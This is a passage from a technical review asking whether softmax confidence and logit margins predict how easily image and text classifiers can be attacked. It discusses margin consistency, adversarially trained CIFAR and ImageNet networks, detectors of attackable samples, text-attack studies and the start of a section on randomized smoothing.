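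Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied milder changes than attacks: small rotations, blur, noise, JPEG compression and shifts in brightness and contrast. They prove a simple relation between such changes and the logit margin. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits. For the predicted class to change, the fall in its logit plus the rise in a rival's must be at least the logit margin m(x), and that sum is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of Δ. So a change of class requires

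m(x) ≤ √2 · ||Δ||

They used the relation to test inputs for robustness without altering them. The test first applies the six changes to each picture in a calibration set, which needs no labels, and records the largest value of √2 · ||Δ|| for each picture. With 999 calibration pictures and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. A new picture passes if its logit margin is above the threshold. If the new pictures come from the same source as the calibration set, the probability that a picture passes and then changes class under one of the six changes is at most 5%. This bound held in all 84 test runs.

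This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, since one number from an ordinary run of the network is enough to certify stability without further computation. However, the 5% is a share of all pictures, not just those that pass. If only one picture in ten passed, half of those could change class and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also covers only the changes used for calibration. An attacker looks for the direction that closes the gap between logits fastest, which blur and rotation don't do, so a threshold calibrated on them gives no protection against attacks.

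## Adversarially trained networks, where the logit margin predicts the input margin

The classifiers in those comparisons were not trained against attacks, and confidence predicted their attack distances inconsistently. The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from adversarially trained networks. At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters a batch of pictures within a fixed limit, and the network learns to give them their original labels. Ngnawé and colleagues measured logit margins and attack distances in 47 such networks. In nearly all of them, ranking the test images by logit margin gave much the same order as ranking them by attack distance.

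The study didn't include ordinary networks for comparison. The team considers input margins uninformative for a network with no robust accuracy, meaning one that classifies no test image correctly under attack. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement over the earlier results comes from adversarial training. Some of it may come from the choice of score, since the logit margin doesn't saturate the way confidence does.

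### A perfect flag requires identical rankings

A network is margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs x1 and x2,

d(x1) ≤ d(x2) exactly when m(x1) ≤ m(x2),

where d is the input margin and m the logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to be a perfect flag. A perfect flag means that for any finite set of inputs and any robustness threshold ε, there is a logit-margin threshold λ such that the inputs with d(x) ≤ ε are exactly those with m(x) ≤ λ.

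To show that consistency is sufficient, for any ε, let x0 be the low-robustness input with the largest input margin, and let λ = m(x0) be its logit margin. An input is low-robustness exactly when its input margin is at most d(x0). By consistency, that happens exactly when its logit margin is at most λ.

To show that consistency is necessary, suppose the rankings disagree about some pair, so that m(x1) ≤ m(x2) but d(x1) > d(x2). Set ε = d(x2). Then x2 is low-robustness and x1 is robust, but any λ high enough to flag x2 also flags x1. For example, let x1 have a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 9/255, and let x2 have a logit margin of 3 and an input margin of 5/255. At ε = 8/255 only x2 should be flagged, but flagging it requires a λ of at least 3, which also flags x1. The published proof doesn't address pairs with equal input margins, but such ties can't make any threshold fail.

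Under the theorem, the relevant measurement is how well the two rankings agree. The theorem doesn't establish that any trained network has the property, and it gives no error rate for a network that has it only approximately.

### The measurements

Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The team also trained several ResNet-18 networks with standard adversarial training and its variants. One variant, TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions for a picture and for its attacked copy. Another, MART, puts extra weight on misclassified pictures. The main experiment covered 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100.

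For each network, the team ran the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the size of the change, which gave every image an attack distance. It counted an image as low-robustness if its l-infinity distance was at most 8/255. As a check, the team compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had distances above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

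That check concerns totals, so it could miss errors in individual distances. The adversarial examples provide another check, because their top two logits should be nearly equal at the boundary. In all but four networks, at least 99% of the adversarial examples had a logit margin below 0.2. In the other four, the 99th percentile of the margin was between 0.6 and 1.6. FAB therefore overshot the boundary on at least some images in those networks, which may have slightly lowered the measured correlations.

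The table shows results for selected networks, each named after its training method or the team that developed that method. The last column gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Network | Kendall's tau | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues (2021) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 13% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (ResNet-18) | 0.74 | 0.95 | 31% | 42% |
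| CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.97 | 18% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 0.68 | 0.93 | 30% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 0.85 | 0.98 | 12% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.97 | 18% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.94 | 30% | 28% |

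Tau ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100. Only Ding's and Xu's networks fell below 0.68. A tau of 0.82 means that ranking images by logit margin and by input margin gives the same order for 91% of image pairs, and a tau of 0.28 means that it does so for 64%. If a batch had equal numbers of robust and low-robustness images, and enough were flagged to catch 95% of the low-robustness ones, 88% of the flags would be correct with Addepalli and colleagues' network. With Ding and colleagues' network, 54% would be correct, hardly better than the 50% expected from flagging at random.

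Tau doesn't fully determine how well the flag works. The TRADES network has almost the same tau as Cui and colleagues' network but produces far more false positives. Tau counts every pair of images, including pairs on the same side of 8/255, while the flag is less accurate only when the ranking reverses a pair on opposite sides.

The relation also held in other settings. Ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist l2 changes had taus of 0.66 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, their false positive rates at 95% recall were between 6% and 22%. On ImageNet, Ngnawé and colleagues tested five networks on 1,000 images at 4/255. Tau ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, and the false positive rate from 25% to 36%. The only vision transformer of the five had the lowest tau, but two related transformer designs reached 0.71 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, so the architecture alone doesn't rule out a close relation.

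### Fragile images can still have high confidence

The logit-margin threshold that catches 95% of low-robustness images differs greatly between networks. It is 1.20 for Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18 and 11.04 for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. With ten classes, a logit margin of 1.20 gives a confidence of at most 0.77, while a margin of 11.04 gives at least 0.9998. The second network's confidence is therefore close to 1 on some low-robustness images. Its low-robustness images are uncertain only relative to its other images, so a fixed confidence threshold would miss many of them.

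Anyone using the flag has to set the threshold separately for each network by attacking a sample of images, but the sample can be small. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked random subsets of the test set, chose a logit-margin threshold from each subset, and used it to estimate the network's robust accuracy on all 10,000 images. For most CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the average error was below two percentage points once the subset reached 300 images, but the estimates were poor for the networks of Ding and Xu. Estimates of tau also changed little with the size of the subset, so a few hundred attacks can show whether a network is suitable for the method.

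The study didn't test confidence, entropy or disagreement between models, and its good results for the logit margin may not carry over to them. Confidence equals 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of exp(−gap) over the rival classes and each gap is the predicted class's logit minus the rival's. With K classes and a logit margin m, which is the smallest gap, s lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1)·exp(−m). The image with the larger margin is therefore guaranteed to have higher confidence only if the two margins differ by more than ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. In Addepalli and colleagues' network, the range of margins below the threshold is narrower than 2.2, so confidence could rank many of those images differently.

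All the test images also came from the same source as the training data. The team left images from other sources, and inputs crafted to defeat the flag, for later research. The input margin also doesn't fully capture robustness within a given distance, because two images may be equally far from the boundary while one has many more harmful changes around it.

### Two networks with weak tracking

The training methods for Ding and colleagues' network and Xu and colleagues' network both aim to enlarge the input margin directly. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes such methods as combining correct classification and a larger input margin in the training objective, with an adjustable weight between them. One plausible explanation is that this training can move the boundary away from an image without raising the image's logit margin in proportion.

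Two other results suggest that margin maximisation in general is not the cause. A second network by Ding and colleagues, trained for l2 changes, reached a tau of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96. *Does simple trump complex?* lists TRADES among the prominent margin-maximising methods, and the two TRADES networks in the main experiment had taus of 0.74 and 0.75. The cause must be more specific, and Ngnawé and colleagues did not isolate it.

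They tested one possible cause of the mismatch, the network's last layer. The classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers (features), and a linear last layer, which turns the features into logits. Because the last layer is linear, the distance from a picture's features to the boundary with another class is the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the features to the nearest boundary. Unequal spacing could therefore distort the ranking. But replacing the logit margin with the exact feature distance raised tau only from 0.28 to 0.32 for Ding's network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for Xu's, so most of the mismatch must arise in the feature extractor.

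The logit margin also fails in different ways on the two networks. If the logit margins of robust and low-robustness images followed bell curves of equal width, Ding's AUROC of 0.67 would imply about 84% false positives at 95% recall, close to the actual 83%. Xu's AUROC of 0.83 would imply 61%, but the actual figure is again 83%. On Xu's network, the logit margin ranks most images reasonably well, but some low-robustness images have very large margins, so reaching 95% recall requires flagging most of the robust images too.

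### Whether the features preserve distance

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature extractor behaves locally like an isometry, meaning that it preserves distances up to a constant factor. It has to do this only in directions that lead straight to the boundary. Under this condition, a picture whose nearest adversarial example is at distance d has features at a distance proportional to d from the boundary in feature space. If the class weights are equally spaced, that distance is also proportional to the logit margin.

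The constant must be the same for every picture, which matches the first-order formula's condition that the slope of the logit margin should vary little between inputs.

As evidence, the team measured the distance between each image's features and those of its adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The correlations are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish an isometry, which requires a constant ratio between the distances.

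Ordinary networks seem to violate the condition badly. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked ordinary CIFAR networks with small image changes aimed at a chosen wrong class. These changes moved an image's features almost all the way to the average features of the target class. In adversarially trained networks, the attacked images stayed grouped around their own class. This is a reason to expect the logit margin to track the input margin less well in ordinary networks, although Su and colleagues did not compare the two margins.

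### Learning a better score from the features

The features of the two exceptional networks can still contain information about distance, even though the logit margin predicts it poorly. To recover this information, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict attack distance from the features. They used 5,000 training images, holding back 1,000 of them for validation. They call the second network's output a pseudo-margin.

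| Network | Score | Kendall's tau | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The gain is especially useful for Xu's network, whose false positive rate is now close to the 30% that bell curves of equal width would imply. The pseudo-margin therefore seems to detect many of the fragile images with large logit margins. Both networks still do worse than the typical adversarially trained network does with its plain logit margin.

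The pseudo-margin requires attacks on several thousand images beforehand, but no attack on a new input. A trained predictor of attack distance can flag fragile inputs that the network's own uncertainty estimate misses, so its success is evidence about the features, not about the original hypothesis.

### Neural collapse

Very long training could weaken margin consistency. When training continues well after a network fits all its training images, the features of each class tend to converge on their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the class weights would be exactly equally spaced, but every image in a class would have the same features and so the same logit margin. The images' input margins could still differ, and the logit margin could not be used to rank them.

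Su and colleagues trained networks for 400 passes through the data and found neural collapse with standard adversarial training too, although the features varied more within each class than in ordinary networks. Collapse was much weaker with TRADES. They measured features of training images, whereas the tau values above come from test images, whose features may not converge as closely.

Ngnawé and colleagues argue that collapse is never quite complete in practice and that the remaining deviation from the class average contains the information about distance. They did not track tau as training continued, which would test that argument directly.

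In a follow-up, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish five subtypes of lung cancer on 143 microscope slides. They gave slides with small logit margins more weight and added a training term to counter collapse. They report a tau of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the logit margin and distance in feature space. But the last layer links those two quantities whatever the feature extractor does, so the result is only weak evidence of how much a slide would have to change to alter its diagnosis.

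Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, correct the logit margin for its slope. Their score estimates the smallest logit margin that an attacker can reach within ε:

s(x) = m(x) − ε · ||∇m(x)||_1

A negative score means the first-order estimate of the input margin is below ε. Jung and Szyller used a reference network to find the CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest scores, relabelled them as the runner-up class, and trained a new network adversarially. With 1% of the training set relabelled, an attack within 8/255 restored the original class for 91% of the images that had taken on the false label. Attacks on ordinary, correctly classified images succeeded 37% of the time. The false labels probably account for part of the gap, because similar images with correct labels pull the prediction back towards the original class. The comparison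 therefore doesn't measure how well the score alone identifies fragile images.

### Greater robustness doesn't guarantee better uncertainty

Ngnawé and colleagues found that tau, which measures how closely a network's logit margins track its input margins, did not depend on robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network has a robust accuracy of only 19%, but its logit margins rank images by input margin well, with a tau of 0.83. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 64% and a tau of 0.43.

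Adversarial training does change the general level of confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. Average confidence on wrong predictions, which they call overconfidence, was consistently lower in the robust networks. Average calibration error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones.

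The figure of 0.67 is hard to reconcile with the usual calibration error. Qin and colleagues measured about 0.025 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and a network that is nearly always right and nearly always confident can't have a large average gap between confidence and accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues' definition includes an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent gives more weight to the confidence levels with the largest gaps, which may explain the size of the figure. The direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

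Lower confidence also did not make errors easier to find on unaltered CIFAR images, where confidence separated right from wrong predictions about equally well in robust and ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's confidence separated them best. The robust networks were clearly better at detecting errors caused by PGD, the type of attack that adversarial training commonly uses, but not errors caused by a random-search attack called Squares. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks had overfitted to the attacks used in their training. None of these comparisons involves input margins, so the robust networks' lower overconfidence is not evidence that their confidence tracks those margins better.

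Some training methods improve robustness but make uncertainty a worse guide to errors. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same two network designs, four ways of augmenting the training images and three random seeds. Their main score for selective classification, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, averaged over all possible answer rates, so lower is better.

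AUGRC mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty ranking. If a is accuracy and A is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, then

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The second term is the lowest value possible at that accuracy, and the first is the increase caused by ranking errors imperfectly. The table gives results in per cent for WideResNet-34-10, a large CIFAR-10 network, with basic augmentation. "Attacked" means under AutoAttack at 8/255.

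| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC for errors, clean | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 86.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 79.9 | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 81.4 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 2.2 | 10.7 |

IKL-AT, a recent refinement of adversarial training, has the highest accuracy under attack. On clean images it is as accurate as standard adversarial training but ranks its errors less well, which raises AUGRC from 2.8 to 3.5. Under attack its AUGRC is lower than the standard method's, but only because it makes fewer errors. It still ranks them less well, with an AUROC of 93.2 against 97.5. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four kinds of augmentation, IKL-AT is more accurate (69.9% against 68.1%) but has a slightly worse AUGRC (8.0 against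 7.9).

In response, Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, an evidential method whose network outputs the Dirichlet parameters α_1, …, α_K. Training combines two objectives. The first rewards correct predictions on clean images and discourages evidence for wrong classes. The second penalises the difference between the logarithms of the parameters for an image and for its attacked copy. During training, the attack searches for the change that maximises this difference, whether or not it alters the predicted class. In a test with another form of augmentation, accuracy under attack fell below 1% without the second objective.

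EV-AT had an average AUGRC of 6.5 across the four kinds of augmentation, against 7.7 for the best older method in the team's comparison of trade-offs. It ranks errors better than TRADES and IKL-AT, but in the table its AUROC is slightly below that of standard adversarial training, and its advantage over that method comes mainly from higher accuracy.

A method can do poorly on the benchmark, which measures how well uncertainty identifies errors, even if its logit margins track input margins closely. TRADES has the lowest AUROC for errors in the table, 79.9%. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a separately trained TRADES network of the same WideResNet-34-10 design and found a tau of 0.75 between logit and input margins, equal to that of their ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. The TRADES network's logit margin separated low-robustness images from robust ones with an AUROC of 95.9%.

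## Predicting which inputs can be attacked from a model's confidence

The logit margin flags most fragile images in adversarially trained networks, but many systems output only confidence, and the two can rank images differently. Raina and Gales (2023) tested confidence directly in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* and concluded that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. They extended the experiment to text in a companion paper, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The image results support the conclusion mainly for very robust images, and much less clearly for the fragile images that a warning system needs to catch.

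### Three detectors for an unseen network

Raina and Gales call an image attackable if the smallest successful change is below 0.05, and robust if it is above 0.39. They call an image universally attackable or universally robust if it meets the corresponding threshold in every network considered.

The aim is to find attackable and robust images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for a target network that the user has not attacked. The user can gather information from three source networks, which they can attack freely. One detector uses the target's own confidence, labeling low-confidence images as attackable and high-confidence images as robust. Another uses the average confidence of the three source networks, for cases where the target's probabilities are unavailable.

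The third detector uses three small trained networks, one for each source network. Each has one hidden layer, takes its source's internal features for an image, and estimates the probability that the image is attackable. The detector averages the three estimates. Raina and Gales then raise the average to a power to get a probability of universal attackability, but this doesn't change the order of the images, so it doesn't affect how well the best threshold works.

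Like the pseudo-margin of Ngnawé and colleagues, this detector was trained on attack results, so confidence could predict less accurately than the detector and still help identify inputs that can be attacked.

### The scores and what they leave open

Raina and Gales score each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are attackable) with recall (the share of attackable images that are flagged). If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attackable images missed, then

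F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

They report the best F1 over all possible thresholds. The table compares the target's own confidence with the trained detector.

| Images to find | Data set | Target's confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| All attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.565 |

For attackable images the two are close, and on CIFAR-10 confidence is slightly ahead. This doesn't fit well with the claim that uncertainty is inadequate. But an F1 score of 0.845 doesn't show that confidence works well, because F1 depends heavily on how common attackable images are.

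Suppose that 740 of 1,000 images are attackable and a detector flags all of them without looking. It makes 740 correct flags and 260 false alarms and misses nothing, so its F1 is 1,480/1,740, or 0.85. In general, if a share π of the images is attackable, flagging everything scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging every input maximizes the expected F1 of an uninformative detector. If a detector gives every input the same score, its expected F1 rises with each additional input it flags, however rare the positives are. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 therefore makes a worthless detector flag everything, and its F1 can still look good.

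The baseline also limits how common attackable images can be in Raina and Gales's data. One of the thresholds they searched over flags everything, so the best F1 can't be below 2π/(1 + π). Rearranging gives

π ≤ F1 / (2 − F1)

The lower score in each row of the table gives the tighter limit on the share of attackable images. At most 52% of the CIFAR-10 images and 73% of the CIFAR-100 images were attackable. If the true shares were at these limits, flagging every image would score 0.683 and 0.845, about the same as the detectors.

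The same F1 scores would be good if the shares of attackable images were well below the limits. The AUROC estimates here assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for attackable and other images. If half of the CIFAR-10 images are attackable, an F1 of 0.693 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70, which is weak. If 30% are attackable, flagging every image gives an F1 of only 0.46, and an F1 of 0.693 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87, which is fairly good.

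A high share of attackable images also brings the F1 scores closer together. If 73% of the CIFAR-100 images are attackable, the scores of 0.845 for confidence and 0.874 for the trained detector correspond, on the same assumption, to AUROCs of about 0.67 and 0.84. A gap of 0.03 in F1 could therefore reflect a large difference in quality. On CIFAR-10, confidence scored higher than the detector on the same images, so the comparison gives no reason to call confidence inadequate. The CIFAR-100 result does give some reason, but how much depends on the share of attackable images.

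Reporting the AUROC, or the share of attackable images next to each F1, would have settled most of this.

### Finding very robust images is a different task

Universally robust images are rare, so a high baseline can't explain the trained detector's F1 of 0.565. By the same formula, they make up at most 1.3% of the CIFAR-100 images, and flagging every image would give an F1 of at most 0.026. Even with perfect recall, an F1 of 0.565 requires a precision of at least 39%, so the detector's flags are about 30 times as likely to be right as flags placed at random.

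Confidence is a poor predictor of which images are universally robust, with a best F1 of only 0.026 over all thresholds. If we select the most confident images, as many as there are universally robust ones, the number of false alarms equals the number of missed images. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, so at most 2.6% of the selected images are universally robust. For example, if 130 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images are universally robust, the 130 most confident images include at most three of them.

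This failure is little evidence about the images the model is least confident about. Referring fragile images to a person requires those images to be the fragile ones, and the order among the most confident doesn't matter. Saturated confidence may explain part of the failure, in which case logit margins might predict fragility better.

Universal robustness is even harder to predict from the target's confidence, because an image has to be robust in all four networks and that confidence comes from only one of them. The trained detector uses the features of the other three.

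The label also may not pick out images far from the boundary. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.39 can turn any image whose values lie between 0.11 and 0.89 into uniform grey. The network assigns uniform grey to one class, so every such image in a different class has a true input margin of at most 0.39, whatever the attack found. A change of this size can also remove 78% of the contrast from an image that ranges from black to white.

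For many of the images labelled robust, the attack therefore probably missed a smaller change that would have worked. The trained detector may have learned partly to predict when the attack fails. That could be useful to someone who expects that particular attack, but it is weaker evidence about how confidence relates to the boundary.

### A stronger attack favours the trained detector

Raina and Gales also tested the detectors against a stronger attack that they had not used in training. On CIFAR-10, confidence scored 0.694 at finding attackable images, and the trained detector scored 0.797. If half the images were attackable, these scores would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.87.

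This result supports their conclusion better than their other results on fragile images do. A stronger attack gives a closer estimate of the true input margin, and the gap is too large to dismiss at any plausible share of attackable images. But the scores for the two attacks, 0.693 and 0.694, can't be compared to judge whether confidence did equally well against both, because the share of attackable images may have changed.

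Images that needed a large change under one attack tended to need a large change under another, which helps to explain why the trained detector still worked. This suggests that attack distance in images depends on more than the choice of attack.

Part of what makes an image easy to attack may be visible without any network. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, found that images tend to be easier to attack when the main object is small and has faint texture. Their score adds up edge strength inside the object and divides it by the size of the image. They ranked 50,000 ImageNet images by this score, built attacks on one network and used them against eight others. Attacks on the 10% of images rated most attackable had an average success rate 13.4% higher than attacks on a random selection. Against adversarially trained networks, the success rate was 12.2% higher.

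Small, faint objects are also hard to classify even without an attack. Liang and colleagues' objective counts every attacked image with a wrong label, which would include images that the network misclassified before the attack, so some of the gain may reflect ordinary errors. Comparing their score with confidence would show whether confidence already captures the effect of size and texture, but they did not do this.

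### Using uncertainty to choose training examples

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to generating attacks, so researchers have tried to identify the images where attacks help most. Raina and Gales propose generating adversarial examples only for images that their detector predicts are attackable, and they describe the detector as successful for this purpose. They name entropy as the existing alternative, which they say Kim, Tack and colleagues use to estimate attackability in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*.

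The method of Kim and colleagues works differently from a selection of uncertain images. It attacks every training image and then gives more weight to some of the results. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) sets out the formula. Write x′_n for the attacked version of image n, H(x′_n) for the entropy of the network's prediction on it, H̄ for the average of this entropy over the batch, and ℓ for the ordinary training loss. The network then minimises

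(1/N) Σ_n (1 + H(x′_n)/H̄) · ℓ(x′_n, y_n)

An attacked image with zero entropy has a weight of 1. One with twice the average entropy has a weight of 3.

Kim and colleagues designed entropy weighting to fix a problem with earlier schemes, which gave more weight to misclassified images or those near the decision boundary. They found that those schemes made the features of different classes overlap and left more attacked images with high entropy, whose labels a targeted attack could easily flip. Entropy weighting raised robust accuracy on several benchmarks. But the entropy is computed on the attacked image, so the result doesn't show whether uncertainty about the unaltered image predicts its input margin, and the method doesn't reduce the number of attacks that have to be run.

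Entropy on the attacked image was more useful than entropy on the unaltered image where researchers have compared them. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies a small student network that learns from the outputs of a robust teacher. Some attacks built against the student also fool the teacher, and the teacher's entropy on the attacked image separated these from the attacks that don't with an AUROC of 0.77. Weighting the training images by this entropy made the student more robust, on every measure used, than weighting them by the teacher's entropy on the unaltered images. However, the study tests which attacks transfer, and that depends only partly on an image's input margin.

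*One-vs-the-Rest Loss* argues from theory and experiments that the logit margin is a more reasonable criterion than entropy for judging and improving robustness. This is consistent with how closely logit margins match attack distances in adversarially trained networks.

### Text classifiers

Text attacks swap words or make other edits, so the limit is on the change in meaning rather than the norm of a change in pixels. In their companion paper, Raina and Gales use TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. They measure the change in meaning by how far the embeddings of the words and the whole sentence move, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning. They call a text attackable if TextFooler succeeds with a change below 0.15, and robust if it needs a change above 0.35.

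They fine-tuned four language models, each with about 110 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and tweets by which of six emotions they expressed. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were the sources, and Electra was the target. The table gives the best F1 score for each detector.

| Texts to find | Data set | Target's confidence | Average confidence of sources | Trained detector |
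|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attackable | Reviews | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| All attackable | Tweets | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Universally attackable | Reviews | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Universally attackable | Tweets | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
| All robust | Reviews | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 |
| All robust | Tweets | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |

Confidence predicts attackable inputs less well on reviews than on images. At most 14% of the reviews can have been attackable, and the trained detector could not score 0.461 unless at least 30% of the reviews it flags are attackable. Its flags are therefore right at least twice as often as random ones. The scores for confidence do not guarantee this. The target's confidence and the sources' average confidence have almost identical scores in most rows, although they come from different networks. A simple explanation is that neither carries much information,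 so the best threshold for both flags nearly every review.

On the reviews, the target's logit margin would also have scored about 0.244, because with only two classes it ranks them in the same order as confidence, apart from rounding ties. Choosing confidence over the logit margin therefore can't explain the low score. The review networks had no adversarial training, which may be why the result differs so much from the one for robust image networks.

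The trained detector no longer clearly outperforms the target's confidence on texts that are attackable in the target but not in all the source networks. On such reviews, the detector scored 0.130 and the target's confidence scored 0.165. On such tweets, the detector scored 0.236 and the target's confidence 0.220. Features from other networks help identify weaknesses that the networks share, but the target's own output is about as good a guide to those they don't.

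Raina and Gales then tried BAE, an attack that also replaces words but uses a language model to propose the substitutes. All three detectors scored 0.555 at finding universally attackable reviews, and between 0.582 and 0.583 on tweets. The scores would agree this closely if all three detectors were flagging every input. In that case, about 38% of the reviews and 41% of the tweets would be universally attackable.

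The reason is that a text's fragility under one attack barely predicts its fragility under the other. Spearman's rho between the two attack distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 across the networks and data sets. The attacks permit different edits, so the nearest adversarial example for one may be forbidden for the other. In a test of four attacks on reviews that BERT classified correctly, each attack succeeded on between 64% and 81% of the reviews, and at least one succeeded on 96%. If the attacks' successes had been independent, that last figure would have been 99.7%, so a text that resists one attack is evidently not much safer from the rest.

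These two rankings are barely correlated, so no uncertainty estimate could track both closely. For text, the hypothesis has to specify which edits the attacker may make, because confidence may predict fragility to one kind of edit but not another.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examines text classifiers whose confidence is close to 1, or close to equal odds, on nearly every input. These classifiers appear much more robust because their probabilities vary too little to guide an attacker's search. If the same thing happens with individual texts, confidence will seem a better predictor of which texts can be attacked than it is. Confidence predicted this poorly in Raina and Gales's experiment, even with any boost from this effect.

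### Language models that answer questions

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked a large language model's inputs by both confidence and attack distance. The nearest evidence concerns harmless rewording. *ProSA* (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions in a set of different wordings and measured the probability each model assigned to its preferred option. The more confident a model was about a question, the less the wording affected it. The hypothesis predicts this, but the confidence measure uses the probabilities from all the wordings, so it can't flag a vulnerable question from a single run. An attacker would also search for the worst wording, which a fixed set may not contain.

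*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gives a reason to distrust uncertainty estimates based on a single prompt. Models can produce very different distributions of answers to prompts that mean the same thing, so a model may look certain under one phrasing and uncertain under another. Sampling answers over several paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy, but it requires altered copies of the input, and the main attraction of an uncertainty flag is that it doesn't need them.

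Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence that a model states in words, such as "80%". Edits that kept the meaning often changed the answer as well. A direct test would check whether the questions that had low stated confidence before the attack needed the smallest edits.

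## Certified radius and confidence in networks smoothed with noise

Most of the comparisons so far used attack distances, which are upper bounds on the input margin, whereas certified radii are lower bounds. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared certified radii with softmax scores in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* and found them nearly unrelated. This is the clearest report of a missing correlation, but much of the result follows from how randomised smoothing computes the radius.

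### From noisy votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and build a second classifier from it. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the base classifier most often gives to noisy copies of the picture. Each copy adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Only the base classifier's top class counts, so each copy casts one vote. To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

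1. Run 100 noisy copies and take the most common class, A, as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p_A on the true share of votes for A. The bound is too high in at most one run in 1,000.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, return A with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

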